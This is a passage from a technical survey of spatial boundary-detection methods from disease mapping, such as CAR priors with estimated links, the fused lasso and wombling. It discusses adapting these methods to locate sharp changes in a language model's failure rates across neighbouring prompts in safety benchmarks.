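One reason is that a missing link doesn't require two neighbours to differ. It only stops the prior from pulling them together, and they may have similar effects anyway. A calculation for a simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose that the cells form a large square grid, all other links are in place, and we know every random effect exactly. If the link between two cells has a prior probability of 50%, the odds that it is present are about

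√2 × e^(−d²/(2σ²))

where d is the difference between the two effects and σ² is the variance in the CAR prior. The factor √2 comes from the constant that makes the prior's probabilities add up to 1, which changes when the grid gains a link. The table also shows what happens with five independent maps that share the same links and have the same difference between the two cells.

| Difference between the two effects | Probability of a link, one map | Probability of a link, five maps |
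|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 85% |
| σ | 46% | 32% |
| 2σ | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 3σ | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

A large difference is good evidence that the link is absent. But identical effects in two cells raise the probability of a link only from 50% to 59%, and noise in the data can only lower that figure. The numbers will differ on other maps, but they fit Lee's simulations, in which, with a 50% prior, only about 3% of the borders with no boundary got a link probability above 75%.

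More maps would raise the 59% limit, but more runs per prompt would only make d more precise. The extra maps may partly explain why Rushworth and colleagues did so much better with five years of data than with one, although the five years also had five times as many cases. An evaluator could get an extra map by running another version of the model on the same prompts, but this would help only if the versions have boundaries in the same places.

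Using more than the average result in each area can also give more information about each link. *Bayesian nonparametric boundary detection for multiple areal data* (Gianella, Beraha and Guglielmi, 2023) studies incomes in greater Los Angeles, where each area has many survey respondents. It models the incomes in each area as a mixture of a few bell curves. All areas share the same curves but combine them in different proportions, and a CAR prior with unknown links smooths these proportions across the map. A border counts as a boundary if the probability of a link across it is below 50%.

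The model's ability to find boundaries depends heavily on the number of curves. In one simulation with 36 areas and 100 observations in each, the model found every boundary correctly with three curves. With ten, it gave every link a probability above 99.9% and found no boundaries. When there are too many curves, different proportions can describe the same distribution, so the proportions no longer show whether two areas are alike. Gianella and colleagues therefore estimate the number of curves too. This adds computing time, and a stress test with 108,000 observations took four days.

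This method adds nothing if each cell is a single prompt that passes or fails, because the failure rate fully describes the distribution of results. It could help when a cell contains many prompts. In one cell, every prompt might fail 20% of the time, while in the next, a fifth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. Both cells have an average failure rate of 20%, so a model of averages would not detect a boundary, even though the prompt-level failure rates are distributed differently. Modelling these rates would require replacing the method's bell curves with distributions suited to values between 0 and 1.

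### Removing links where the areas are dissimilar

Lee and Mitchell avoid estimating hundreds of separate links. They assume that abrupt changes in risk occur between populations that differ in some measurable way, so a few parameters can determine all the links:

w_ij = 1 if exp(−(α₁z_ij1 + … + α_q z_ijq)) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Each z is the absolute difference between the two areas in one characteristic, divided by the standard deviation of such differences across all borders. The α's can't be negative, so a greater difference can only make a boundary more likely. The model takes the case counts, W and the characteristics, and produces a set of boundaries and estimates of which characteristics account for them.

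For lung cancer in Greater Glasgow, they tried smoking rates, the share of schoolchildren from ethnic minorities, and house prices, but only smoking mattered. Its estimated α was 0.257, so the model removes a link when the scaled difference in smoking exceeds ln(2)/0.257, or about 2.7. This produced 162 boundaries, 23.1% of all borders. Most coincided with sizeable changes in estimated risk, but some did not, including a closed boundary in the south of the city, where neighbouring areas had different smoking rates but similar cancer risks. The model also missed some places where risk appeared to jump.

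The quality of the characteristics matters greatly. Lee and Mitchell ran simulations in which 74 of the 701 borders were true boundaries, with the average risk raised by about 49% on one side. They varied how well the dissimilarity measure separated true boundaries from other borders. The last column below is calculated from their detection rates.

| Separation (in standard deviations) | True boundaries found | Other borders wrongly flagged | Share of flagged borders that are false |
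|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.97% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 4.9% | 30% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 11.6% | 51% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 19.2% | 65% |
| 1 | 55.7% | 19.1% | 74% |
| 0 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 84% |

The method flags very few borders when the measure contains no information, which fits Lee and Mitchell's description of it as conservative when the measure is poor. A moderately good measure is more likely to produce false boundaries. At a separation of 2 standard deviations, the method finds about 65 true boundaries and 120 false ones.

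Even with a perfect measure, the method misses more boundaries when the difference in risk is smaller. It found 94% of boundaries where the average risk differed by about 22%, and 48% where it differed by about 11%.

The rule is also rigid. If it removes the link between two areas whose smoking rates differ by 15 points, it must also remove every link between areas whose rates differ by more, regardless of the case counts. It can never place a boundary between two areas with identical characteristics.

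Lee and Mitchell's other method, which had an error of 9.6% in the earlier comparison on maps with jumps, needs no characteristics. As Lee explains, it alternates between estimating the risks with the links fixed and re-estimating the links with the risks fixed. It is fast, but it classifies each link as present or absent without giving a probability.

### Using earlier data as prior information

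If the data can't identify the links, the model needs other information, which Lee takes from an earlier map of the same disease. For each area, the method calculates the logarithm of the earlier year's observed cases divided by its expected cases. The closer two neighbours' values are, the higher the prior probability of a link between them. That probability is the share of all pairs of areas, neighbours or not, whose values differ by more than those of the two neighbours. The method then outputs an updated probability for every link.

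Lee tested this on simulated maps of Glasgow in which the earlier and current data had a correlation of 0.95. Lee counted a border as a boundary if the link was more likely absent than present. "Larger jumps" are differences of 1 in log risk, and "smaller jumps" are differences of 0.5.

| | True boundaries found | Other borders correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Larger jumps, 50% prior | 86% | 66% |
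| Larger jumps, prior from earlier data | 98% | 84% |
| Larger jumps, earlier data alone | 100% | 89% |
| Smaller jumps, 50% prior | 86% | 65% |
| Smaller jumps, prior from earlier data | 93% | 78% |
| Smaller jumps, earlier data alone | 79% | 80% |

The earlier data clearly help, but for the larger jumps, comparing neighbours in those data worked slightly better than fitting the whole model. The model was more useful for the smaller jumps, where one year of data was not enough.

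The choice of prior hardly affected the estimated risks. For the larger jumps, the typical error was 3.2% with the 50% prior and 3.3% with the prior from earlier data, compared with 4.1% for the ordinary Leroux prior. A model can therefore estimate risk well even when its boundaries are unreliable. An evaluator who only checks the accuracy of predicted failure rates would not notice that the boundaries are unreliable.

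To analyse the real admissions in 2010, Lee used the 2009 figures as the earlier data. The share of borders with more than a 75% probability of being a boundary rose from 3.1% to 13.7%, and these boundaries looked more plausible on the map. But the 2010 data changed the probability by more than 50 percentage points on only 4 of the 701 borders. The 2010 boundary map therefore mostly reflects the 2009 data, which is acceptable only if little changed between the two years.

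### Giving areas shared levels

A continuous prior can make two neighbours very similar, but the probability that their effects are exactly equal is zero. Gao, Banerjee and Ritz (2022), in *Bayesian Models for Multivariate Difference Boundary Detection in Areal Data*, use a Dirichlet process, a prior that makes areas share a limited set of values. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of possible levels θ₁, θ₂, … from a normal distribution.
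2. Give each level a share of the probability. The first gets a random fraction of the total, the next gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on.
3. Give each area a hidden score between 0 and 1, with similar scores for areas that are close together.
4. Assign each area the level whose share contains its score.

Suppose that three levels have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Areas with scores of 0.42 and 0.47 both get the first level, so their effects are exactly equal. An area with a score of 0.53 gets the second level. Because the levels are independent draws, that may be a large jump, even though the scores are close. The output is the probability that two neighbours have different levels,

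P(φ_i ≠ φ_j | data)

Gao and colleagues simulated two diseases on the map of California's 58 counties, where 75 of the 139 borders were true boundaries for one disease and 78 for the other. When they flagged about as many borders as there were true boundaries, they found around 85% of the true ones. Random guessing would have found a little over half. They generated the data with the same kind of prior that they then fitted, so the method may do worse on real data. Modelling the two diseases together worked better than modelling each separately.

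When applied to four cancers in California, the method found about 85 boundaries for lung cancer, or 61% of all borders, using a threshold that kept the expected share of false boundaries at 5%. The method tests only whether two levels differ, not by how much, so a tiny difference counts as a boundary if the data are precise enough. Where rates change gradually, it would have to divide the change into steps and report boundaries between them. An evaluator looking for sharp changes should use the same fitted model to compute the probability that two rates differ by at least, for example, 30 percentage points.

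If a model includes known risk factors, its boundaries show where the unexplained part of the risk changes. When Gao and colleagues added smoking rates, 22 boundaries disappeared for cancer of the larynx and 25 for cancer of the oesophagus. In Lake County 25.5% of adults smoked, compared with 12.7% in neighbouring Sonoma, and this gap accounted for the difference between the two counties in both cancers. Other boundaries appeared, such as one for lung cancer between Fresno and Monterey. Similarly, a model of prompts that includes length as a known factor could show no boundary at 1,000 words even if the failure rate jumps there. Lee recommends leaving such factors out when the aim is to find boundaries in the risk itself.

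### Choosing clusters or candidate maps first

It is also possible to settle the structure of the map before estimating the risks. Adin, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A two-stage approach to estimate spatial and spatio-temporal disease risks*, start with training data and repeatedly merge similar areas, which produces a series of possible maps with fewer and fewer clusters. They then fit a two-level model to each map. In simplified form, the logarithm of the risk in area i is

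ln(R_i) = β₀ + φ_i + ψ_c(i)

where φ_i is the area's own effect and ψ_c(i) is the effect of the cluster that contains it. Risk can therefore jump between clusters and vary smoothly within them. In simulations, the method outperformed an earlier proposal, and Adin and colleagues used it to map deaths from stomach cancer across Spain.

Because each area belongs to one cluster, the edges of clusters always form closed loops or end at the edge of the map, but real boundaries often do neither. On a map of respiratory disease in Glasgow, Lee and Mitchell found a high-risk area with four neighbours. The model put boundaries between this area and its three low-risk neighbours, but not between it and the fourth, which had medium risk. A clustering would have to put the fourth neighbour on one side of the boundary or the other.

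Yin, Anderson, Lee and Napier published a method in 2025 that chooses among whole adjacency matrices instead of clusters. An optimisation algorithm first generates a set of candidate matrices, each with different links removed. A Bayesian model then uses these candidates to estimate the risks and the boundaries. The model selects from a list instead of estimating hundreds of links separately, and boundaries need not be closed. But it can't find a boundary that is missing from every candidate, so the *Supplementary material to Risk estimation and boundary detection in Bayesian disease mapping* tests how the number of candidates affects the results. Finding the single best set of links to remove is computationally intractable in general, so a practical list may leave it out.

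### The fused lasso

The fused lasso is a non-Bayesian method that works on any graph, including a nearest-neighbour graph of prompts. It finds the rates x_i that minimise

Σ (x_i − y_i)² + λ Σ |x_i − x_j|

where y_i are the raw rates, the second sum covers all linked pairs, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. The only change from the CAR calculation is that the penalty uses absolute differences instead of squared ones, so spreading a cliff over several cells no longer reduces the penalty. The solution consists of groups of linked cells with exactly equal rates, and the links between groups are the boundaries.

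| λ | Six-cell row | Five-cell row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.70, 0.08, 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |

The cliff shrinks but remains a single step. The isolated failure disappears when λ is 1, whereas the CAR prior left the failing cell with a rate of 0.45. With more neighbours, a smaller λ is enough to remove the failure. If a failing prompt has 20 neighbours that never fail, its rate falls to about 1 − 10λ, which reaches zero when λ is about 0.1.

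In the Bayesian version that Richardson and colleagues tested, the estimate is an average over many plausible maps. The jumps are in slightly different places on each map, so averaging blurs the edges that the fused lasso keeps sharp. However, the fused lasso gives no probability for any boundary. It has a single best solution for each λ, which fast algorithms can find on large graphs. To choose λ, an evaluator could hide some of the runs for each prompt and see which value best predicts them.

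### What each method would need for prompts

The adaptations below are proposals, not published methods.

| Method | What the evaluator would need | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, then flag | A smooth model and a minimum size of jump | Probability that each linked pair differs by that much |
| Estimated links | Results from several related models on the same prompts | Probability that each link is absent |
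| Dissimilarity | Recorded features, such as format, length, language and topic | Boundaries and the features that account for them |
| Earlier results | A previous model's results on the same prompts | Updated probability for each link |
| Shared levels | Enough runs to distinguish the levels | Probability that two neighbours have different levels |
| Clusters first | Separate runs for clustering and for estimation | Groups of prompts and their failure rates |
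| Fused lasso | A value for λ | Groups of prompts with equal estimated rates |

The dissimilarity method seems best suited to edit graphs and template grids, where the evaluator knows exactly how two neighbours differ. If there are 30 types of edit, the model has at most 30 parameters, even if the graph has thousands of links. But the model would apply the same rule everywhere. If replacing a dash with a colon causes failures only in long prompts, the model has to either remove that type of link in all prompts or keep it in all of them. The evaluator could add a feature for "punctuation change in a long prompt", but would first have to suspect that the combination matters. On a map of unrelated prompts, useful features would be harder to find, and moderately informative ones can produce more false boundaries than true ones.

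Earlier results are easy to get because developers usually run the same benchmarks on each new model, but Lee's formula would need changing to handle the many prompts with no failures. In five runs per prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe responses to 4,923 of Broadwater and Broadwater's 5,694 prompts, or 86%, so in about three-quarters of all pairs, neither prompt has any failures. If two neighbours both have no failures, at most a quarter of all pairs differ by more than they do. The formula would therefore give their link a probability of 25% or less, even though their results are identical. Counting ties as larger differences would raise that probability to 100%. The evaluator would also have to add a small number to each count, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

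Using a previous model's results in the prior could also hide new problems. If an update creates a failure region where the old model had none, the prior will favour links across the region's edge, and the new data may be too weak to outweigh it. A safer approach would be to fit the spatial model both with and without the earlier results, and to run more tests wherever the two sets of boundaries differ.

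If an analyst uses the same data to form clusters and to estimate their rates, random highs and lows will make the clusters look more different than they are. Using separate data is easier with prompts than with diseases. Disease counts for a given period can't be collected a second time, so the data used to form the clusters usually have to come from earlier years. An evaluator can generate 20 responses per prompt, use 10 to form the clusters and keep the other 10 to estimate the failure rates.

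Benchmark size could be an obstacle for the Bayesian methods. Statisticians have mostly used priors with adjustable links on maps of up to about 1,000 areas, but benchmarks often have several thousand prompts. An evaluator might therefore use the fused lasso on the full graph to find candidate boundaries, then fit a Bayesian model to a few hundred prompts around each one. The evaluator would need to run the model under test again on those prompts, for the same reason as with clustering.

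## Wombling, or measuring how steeply a surface changes across a line

The boundary-aware priors above mostly work on links between cells. If the inputs have coordinates, an evaluator can instead fit a continuous surface to the failure rates, draw a line on the map, and measure how steeply the surface rises or falls across that line. In 1951 Womble measured how quickly several biological traits change along a path and took a weighted sum of the rates. Banerjee and Gelfand developed a Bayesian version for scattered points in 2006. *A Nonparametric and Functional Wombling Methodology* (Barratt and Aston, 2025) restates the Bayesian version before proposing an alternative.

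### From a fitted surface to a slope

The Bayesian method starts with a Gaussian process Z(s), where s is a location on the map. The slope at s in direction u is the limit of

(Z(s + hu) − Z(s)) / h

as h shrinks to zero. The values of a Gaussian process have a joint normal distribution, so this ratio is also normal. If the kernel is smooth enough, the limit exists and is normal too. The surface and its gradient ∇Z then have a joint distribution, and differentiating the kernel gives their covariances. Once the evaluator has results y, the gradient at s has

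mean = G(s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

variance = −∇²K(0) − G(s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ G(s)

Here K is the covariance as a function of the displacement between two locations, and ∇²K(0) contains its second derivatives at zero. Σ is the covariance matrix of the results, μ is their expected value, and G(s) contains the derivatives of the covariance between s and each tested location. The mean is the slope of the fitted surface, and the variance measures the uncertainty in that slope.

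The kernel also determines which slopes are plausible before any tests. With the covariance σ²e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)), the slope in any direction has a prior standard deviation of σ/ℓ. If σ is 0.3 and ℓ is 0.5, this is 0.6 per unit of distance, so a slope of 4 would be more than six standard deviations from zero.

For a curve C on the map, let n(s) be the direction at right angles to the curve at s. The total wombling measure adds up the slope in that direction along the whole curve, and the average measure divides the total by the curve's length:

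Γ(C) = ∫_C n(s)·∇Z(s) dℓ

Γ̄(C) = Γ(C) / length of C

Suppose a line is 2 units long. The failure rate rises across it at 0.6 per unit of distance along a quarter of its length and at 0.1 along the rest. The total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and dividing by the length gives an average of 0.225. Longer curves tend to have larger totals, so the average is better for comparing curves. However, the average can hide a short steep stretch, just as a benchmark average can hide a failure region.

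Software usually breaks the curve into short straight segments, draws many plausible surfaces given the data, and calculates the measure for each surface. The resulting values give an interval for every segment and for the whole curve. A common rule is to call the curve a wombling boundary if the 95% interval for its measure excludes zero. Barratt and Aston also mention dividing the estimate by its standard deviation and comparing the resulting scores across curves.

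Neither rule requires an abrupt change, and the shared-levels method of Gao and colleagues doesn't either. An evaluator should instead calculate the probability that the slope exceeds a stated minimum.

The measure also depends on the direction of the slope. If the failure rate rises across one half of a line and falls equally steeply across the other half, the total is zero. Integrating the absolute slope would prevent this, but random slopes from noise would then add up instead of cancelling out. Matchev and colleagues tried it in their particle-physics examples and found it less sensitive for this reason. Keeping the sign and reporting each segment's slope as well as the total is safer.

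### Curvature

Halder, Banerjee and Dey (2023), in *Bayesian Modeling with Spatial Curvature Processes*, add a measure of curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes across the curve. They tested both measures on a surface made of sine waves, with heights between −20 and 20, so they could calculate the true values. The table shows the averages for four curves, with 95% intervals in brackets.

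| Curve | True slope | Estimated slope | True curvature | Estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, around a trough | −61.5 | −65.0 (−92.4 to −38.6) | 731.9 | 768.0 (599.3 to 913.7) |
| B, around a peak | 40.9 | 49.2 (20.5 to 73.1) | −808.0 | −850.8 (−1,067.0 to −630.1) |
| C, around a peak | 84.0 | 85.7 (59.8 to 110.0) | −558.6 | −505.0 (−767.6 to −241.6) |
| D, along a hillside | −110.8 | −113.3 (−153.2 to −77.0) | 11.3 | −94.6 (−386.9 to 233.8) |

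All eight intervals contain the true value. The surface is steepest across curve D but nearly straight there, so its curvature is close to zero. The method recovers slopes well on a smooth surface, but sine waves have no jumps, so this doesn't test how it handles one.

Curvature could help an evaluator measure the width of a change. On a smoothed cliff, the slope is greatest in the middle, where the curvature is zero. The curvature is strongest at two places, one near the top and one near the bottom, with opposite signs, so the distance between them indicates how wide the change is.

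Measuring curvature requires a smoother surface than measuring slope, because the kernel must be differentiable four times, while twice is enough for slope. The number of curvature terms also grows quickly with dimension. A map with d dimensions has d(d+1)/2 of them at each point, or 524,800 for an embedding with 1,024 numbers. An evaluator who needs the curvature in only one direction can calculate it directly.

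### Changes over time and whole curves of results

*Bayesian Spatiotemporal Wombling* (Halder, Li and Banerjee, 2024) extends wombling to data that vary over time as well as space, where a boundary can move, as when a cloud of smog drifts across a region. A moving curve sweeps out a surface over time, so the method divides this surface into triangles and integrates the rates of change over them. An evaluator could use the training step as the time axis and follow a boundary through saved versions of a model. This would work only if failure rates change gradually from one version to the next, because the method assumes smoothness in time too.

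Barratt and Aston extend wombling to spatial data in which each observation is a function rather than a single number. For prompts, this could be the failure rate at every sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's responses are). Their method doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed. It fits a semivariogram, then finds the weighted sum of the observations that best predicts the wombling measure. To test whether the result is unusual, it removes the estimated spatial correlation from the data, then repeatedly shuffles what is left, restores the correlation and recalculates the measure.

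They applied this to the shape of the first Covid-19 wave in 380 British local authorities, comparing 20 borders between regions. London's borders with the East and South East of England had the two largest measures, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.021. The border between Wales and the South West had the third-largest measure, about a third as large as those two, but its p-value was 0.61. That border is very short, so its estimate is noisy. Among the 18 borders outside London, the lowest p-value was 0.137.

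### Software and a recent application

*nimblewomble* (Halder and Banerjee, 2025) provides an R package that fits the Gaussian process and calculates slopes and curvatures. The user has to choose the curve in advance. On a 24-core computer, fitting the surface took 18 seconds for 100 points, 2.5 minutes for 500 and 16.4 minutes for 1,000. With 100 points, calculating the measures for a curve made of 257 points took another 32 minutes. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process eventually grows with the cube of the number of points. At that rate, fitting Broadwater and Broadwater's 5,694 prompts would take about two days, not counting the wombling itself.

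The package paper gives an incorrect formula for the prior variance of the wombling measure along a straight segment. For a segment of length t, this variance is the integral, for x from −t to t, of some function g(x) multiplied by t − |x|. The paper multiplies g(x) by t instead. For short segments, the mistake roughly doubles the variance, which would make the error bars too wide. *Bayesian Wombling for Tracking Invasive Species* (Halder, Stinziano and Persi, 2026) gives the correct formula. However, both papers report identical intervals for the same simulation, which the two formulas can't both produce, so users should check which formula their version of the package contains.

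The invasive species study applies the method to counts of two insects and a grass in North America. The table shows the total measures for one curve per species, based on the logarithm of the counts.

| Species | Total slope (95% interval) | Total curvature (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hemlock woolly adelgid | 0.22 (−0.002 to 0.47) | −0.19 (−0.86 to 0.51) |
| Spotted lanternfly | 6.40 (4.35 to 8.71) | −6.68 (−20.54 to 7.76) |
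| Japanese stiltgrass | 3.01 (1.98 to 4.13) | −6.89 (−12.00 to −1.95) |

By the usual rule, the lanternfly's curve is a boundary for slope, the stiltgrass's curve is a boundary for both slope and curvature, and the adelgid's curve narrowly fails to qualify. But the analysts drew each curve where the fitted surface already looked steep and then tested it on the same data, so the steepness may be partly noise. As with clustering, an evaluator should use one set of responses to draw the curve and another to test it.

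### Where the curve comes from

Sometimes the analyst has a curve in mind before seeing the data, such as a river or a mountain range. For prompts, the curve could be the line between numbers with ten digits and numbers with eleven, or the length at which a prompt no longer fits in the model's context window. Measuring the change across a curve chosen in advance gives a result that is easy to interpret, but it can't find a boundary that nobody suspected.

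Another option is to use a level curve, which joins points where the fitted surface has the same height. The surface is steepest at right angles to its level curves, so slopes don't cancel out along them. Level curves also suit failure regions, because the edge of a region defined by a 30% threshold is the 30% level curve. The wombling measure then shows how steeply the failure rate rises at that edge.

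However, the fitted surface always rises towards the inside of such a region, so the estimated slope can't average out to zero, even if the whole region is noise. Only the error bars can show that the slope may not be real. The analyst can also click on points on the map and let the software join them with straight lines or a smooth curve. This has the same problem if the points are chosen from the fitted surface.

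Matchev and colleagues avoid supplying a curve. They look for jumps in the density of particle collisions, and their method works as follows:

1. Draw lines between neighbouring data points to divide the map into triangles. This is called a Delaunay triangulation, and two points are neighbours if their Voronoi cells touch.
2. Fit a flat plane through the values at each triangle's three corners. The plane's slope is the estimated gradient in that triangle.
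3. Rescale the slopes for differences in noise and average each one with those of nearby triangles.
4. Try straight lines across the whole map, and calculate the average slope across each one from the triangles that it passes through.
5. Pick the line with the largest average.

In the main example, 500 points lay in a square, with the left half five times as dense as the right. The best line was exactly on the true boundary. With 1,000 points and a density ratio of only 1.5, the best line was still close to the boundary. The surface's average slope across that line was 0.19, compared with 0.08 for a more typical line.

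Without the rescaling, nearly all the steepest triangles were scattered across the dense half, where random variation was greater, rather than clustered at the boundary. Failure rates have a similar problem, because their noise is greatest near 50%. Very close prompts cause an even bigger problem. If two near-duplicates are 0.01 apart and one fails once in five runs while the other never fails, the slope between them is 20. A real jump from 5% to 95% between prompts 0.5 apart has a slope of only 1.8. An evaluator would have to divide each slope by its expected noise before ranking the slopes.

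One way to reduce noise is to move each point repeatedly to the centre of its Voronoi cell. With this smoothing, the boundary was clearest after five to seven rounds but began to break up after 20.

The shape of the candidate curves also matters. When the true boundary was a circle, the search through straight lines found many equally good lines, all tangent to the circle, which outline it only when taken together. An evaluator who tries only simple shapes may likewise get several pieces of a more complicated boundary.

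### A true jump has no slope

The main objection to wombling is that it assumes a differentiable surface. The slope at a true jump is infinite, but the fitted surface has a finite slope there, and its size depends partly on how much the method has smoothed the data.

Suppose that the failure rate jumps from 0 to 1, and the method blurs it with a normal curve of standard deviation h. The maximum slope is then

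1/(h√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/h

The table compares this jump with a rise from 0 to 1 that really is gradual. The rise has the shape of a jump already blurred with a width of 0.2, so its true maximum slope is 2.0.

| Smoothing width h | Measured slope of the jump | Measured slope of the gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

When h is 0.5, the two are almost indistinguishable. The jump's measured slope also falls from 4.0 to 0.8 between the last two rows, although the failure rate hasn't changed. A reported slope therefore means little without the smoothing width.

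Matchev and colleagues show the same effect in their field, where imprecise detectors blur the data before analysis. They took a density with a sharp step and blurred it with a standard deviation of 0.2. By the formula above, the slope at the step falls from infinity to about 2.7 for a density ratio of 5, and to 0.8 for a ratio of 1.5. They also warn that interpolating between data points can hide true boundaries.

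A Gaussian process also spreads a step over some width, which depends on the kernel, the noise and the distance between tested inputs. It doesn't blur the step in exactly the same way, and it may add ripples on either side. If the evaluator adds more data and refits the kernel, the estimated slope at a true jump should keep growing, while the estimated slope of a gradual rise should settle near its true value.

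The size of a jump is easier to estimate than its slope. In the example above, the blurred failure rates at two points 0.2 on either side of the jump differ by 0.95 when h is 0.1, but by only 0.31 when h is 0.5. The points therefore need to be farther apart when the smoothing width is larger. An evaluator should report this difference and the distance between the points along with the slope.

Wombling can detect a jump even though it can't measure the jump's slope. Barratt and Aston tested this in 1,024 simulations, each with observations at 100 random locations. In one set-up, the average values jumped across one line segment but not another. Their method and an extension of Banerjee and Gelfand's Bayesian method both assume a smooth surface, but Barratt and Aston's became much more likely to choose the segment with the jump as the jump grew. It detected smaller jumps than the Bayesian method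 and ran about ten times as fast. The methods only had to choose between two known segments, which is much easier than searching a whole map.

### Rougher kernels

One reply to the objection is to use a kernel that allows a rougher surface. The Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that controls roughness:

| ν | Surface | What wombling can measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Continuous, but has no slope | Nothing |
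| 3/2 | Has a slope | Slope |
| 5/2 | Has a slope and a curvature | Slope and curvature |
| Infinite | Has derivatives of every order | Slope and curvature |

The nimblewomble package offers the last three. Lowering ν from infinity to 3/2 lets the surface turn more sharply, so it can follow a cliff more closely. But no Matérn surface can jump, and the roughest one in the table has no slope for wombling to measure.

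A rougher kernel also can't make up for missing tests. If two neighbouring prompts are 0.1 apart and have failure rates of 5% and 95%, any smooth surface through both results has a slope of at least 9 somewhere between them. Those two results are consistent with both a steady slope of 9 and a jump.

### Models that can jump

The other solution is to replace the smooth surface with one that can jump abruptly. A treed Gaussian process, which Gramacy and Lee introduced in 2008, divides the map with a decision tree. Each split separates the inputs at one value of one coordinate, such as "more than ten digits", and each piece gets its own Gaussian process. Inputs on one side of a split then have no influence on estimates on the other side. The method averages the predictions of many trees, giving more weight to those that explain the data well.

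Splitting also saves computing time. A single Gaussian process on 5,000 prompts needs about 5,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹¹, steps per kernel update. Ten pieces with 500 prompts each need about 1.25 × 10⁹, a hundredth as many. But the method has to explore many trees, and each piece has less data.

Treed models suit template grids, where each coordinate is a setting the evaluator controls. They suit embeddings less well, because a single coordinate usually has no clear meaning. A boundary that runs diagonally across several coordinates would need a staircase of small splits.

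A jump Gaussian process, which Park introduced in 2022, works locally. To estimate the failure rate of one prompt, it goes through these steps:

1. Find the nearest tested prompts, for example the closest 50.
2. Divide them with a simple boundary, such as a straight line, into those on the same side as the target and those on the other side.
3. Fit a Gaussian process using only the prompts on the target's side.
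4. Adjust the boundary to match the fit, and repeat until both settle.

With 50 neighbours, each fit takes about 125,000 steps, so one fit at each of 5,000 prompts takes about 6 × 10⁸. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of prompts rather than to its cube, although each prompt needs several rounds of fitting. The boundary can run in any direction, and the evaluator doesn't have to supply it.

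High dimensions are a problem here too. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to line up. In an embedding with 1,024 numbers, it can therefore split 50 neighbours in any way, including into those that happened to fail and those that didn't. Deep jump Gaussian processes, which appeared in 2025, address this by learning a projection of the inputs onto a few dimensions, which can differ between parts of the map, and looking for the jump there. This makes the search for a boundary more meaningful, but the model has to learn the projection from the same limited data.

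All these models need adapting for failure counts, because their standard versions assume normally distributed noise. This matters most when each prompt is run only once. Every result is then 0 or 1, so a model that fits two distinct levels may find them even if every prompt has a failure rate of 50%. Running each prompt several times and modeling the counts as binomial would reduce this risk.

### What carries over to prompts

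Wombling works much the same on a template grid with two numerical settings as it does on an ordinary map. In an embedding, however, a boundary is a hypersurface too large to integrate over. Triangulation also fails there, because estimating a plane's slope in 1,024 dimensions takes at least 1,025 prompts.

The slope in a single direction is still easy to calculate in any number of dimensions. An evaluator can follow the fitted surface along the straight line between two tested prompts. Adding up the slope along that line gives the difference between the fitted failure rates at its ends. Lu and Carlin compute the same quantity for neighbouring districts, apart from the sign, so for pairs of prompts, surface wombling and area wombling measure the same difference.

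For a boundary the evaluator already suspects, such as the one between ten and eleven digits, many such pairs could replace the integral. The evaluator would choose pairs of similar prompts on opposite sides of the boundary, divide each pair's difference in failure rate by the distance between the prompts, and average the results. This proposed substitute measures the change only where there are prompts to compare.

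Another difficulty is that a point between two prompts may not be the embedding of any text. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the point halfway between "How do I stop a Python process?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" is (0.875, 0.125). The fitted surface has a height and a slope there, but if no text has that embedding, the model under test has no failure rate at that point.

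Text also has no counterpart to the limit in the definition of slope, because an evaluator can't make an edit smaller and smaller. For example, there is no way to partly replace "stop" with "kill". A steep slope between two prompts is best treated as a reason to run both prompts enough times to measure the difference directly.

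## Deciding which detected boundaries are real

Almost any two neighbouring prompts have at least slightly different failure rates, so an evaluator needs a rule for which differences to report as boundaries. With a Bayesian model, evaluators usually start with the posterior probability that two neighbours differ. The software draws thousands of maps of failure rates that are plausible given the data. If the failure rates of two prompts differ by at least 30 percentage points on 9,200 of 10,000 maps, the probability of a jump that large is 92%.

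### The smallest difference that counts

Under a continuous prior, such as a CAR prior or a Gaussian process, two rates are never exactly equal. Even failure rates of 5.0000% and 5.0003% count as different, so the probability of a difference is 1 for every link, whatever the data. Testing whether the rates differ at all would therefore flag every border on the map, as Aiello and Banerjee (2023) point out in *Detecting Spatial Health Disparities Using Disease Maps*.

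One solution is a discrete prior, such as the Dirichlet process described earlier, which lets neighbours have exactly the same level. The other is to keep the continuous prior and set a minimum difference. Wu and Banerjee calculate

v_ij = P(|φ_i − φ_j| / s_ij > ε | data)

where s_ij is the posterior standard deviation of the difference between the two effects, and ε is the minimum. Dividing by s_ij has a useful property. In their basic model, links keep the same ranking whatever ε is, so the top 50 boundaries don't depend on an arbitrary choice.

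But the minimum then depends on s_ij. If ε is 1.3, a difference has to exceed 13 percentage points when s_ij is 10 points, but only 1.3 points if extra runs reduce s_ij to 1 point. Wu and Banerjee suggest choosing the ε that maximizes the model's average uncertainty about which links exceed it. In their main simulation, at least half of all borders then counted as true boundaries. An evaluator looking for sharp changes should instead set the minimum in percentage points and accept that the ranking may change with the minimum chosen.

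The scale used to compare effects also matters. In a simulation with counts, Wu and Banerjee found that a model of the logarithm of risk favoured boundaries between low-risk areas. The log-odds scale used for failure rates similarly favours boundaries between regions with low failure rates. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is a difference of 2.3 on that scale, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a difference of only 0.8. The evaluator should convert the effects back to failure rates before comparing them.

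### Controlling the share of false boundaries

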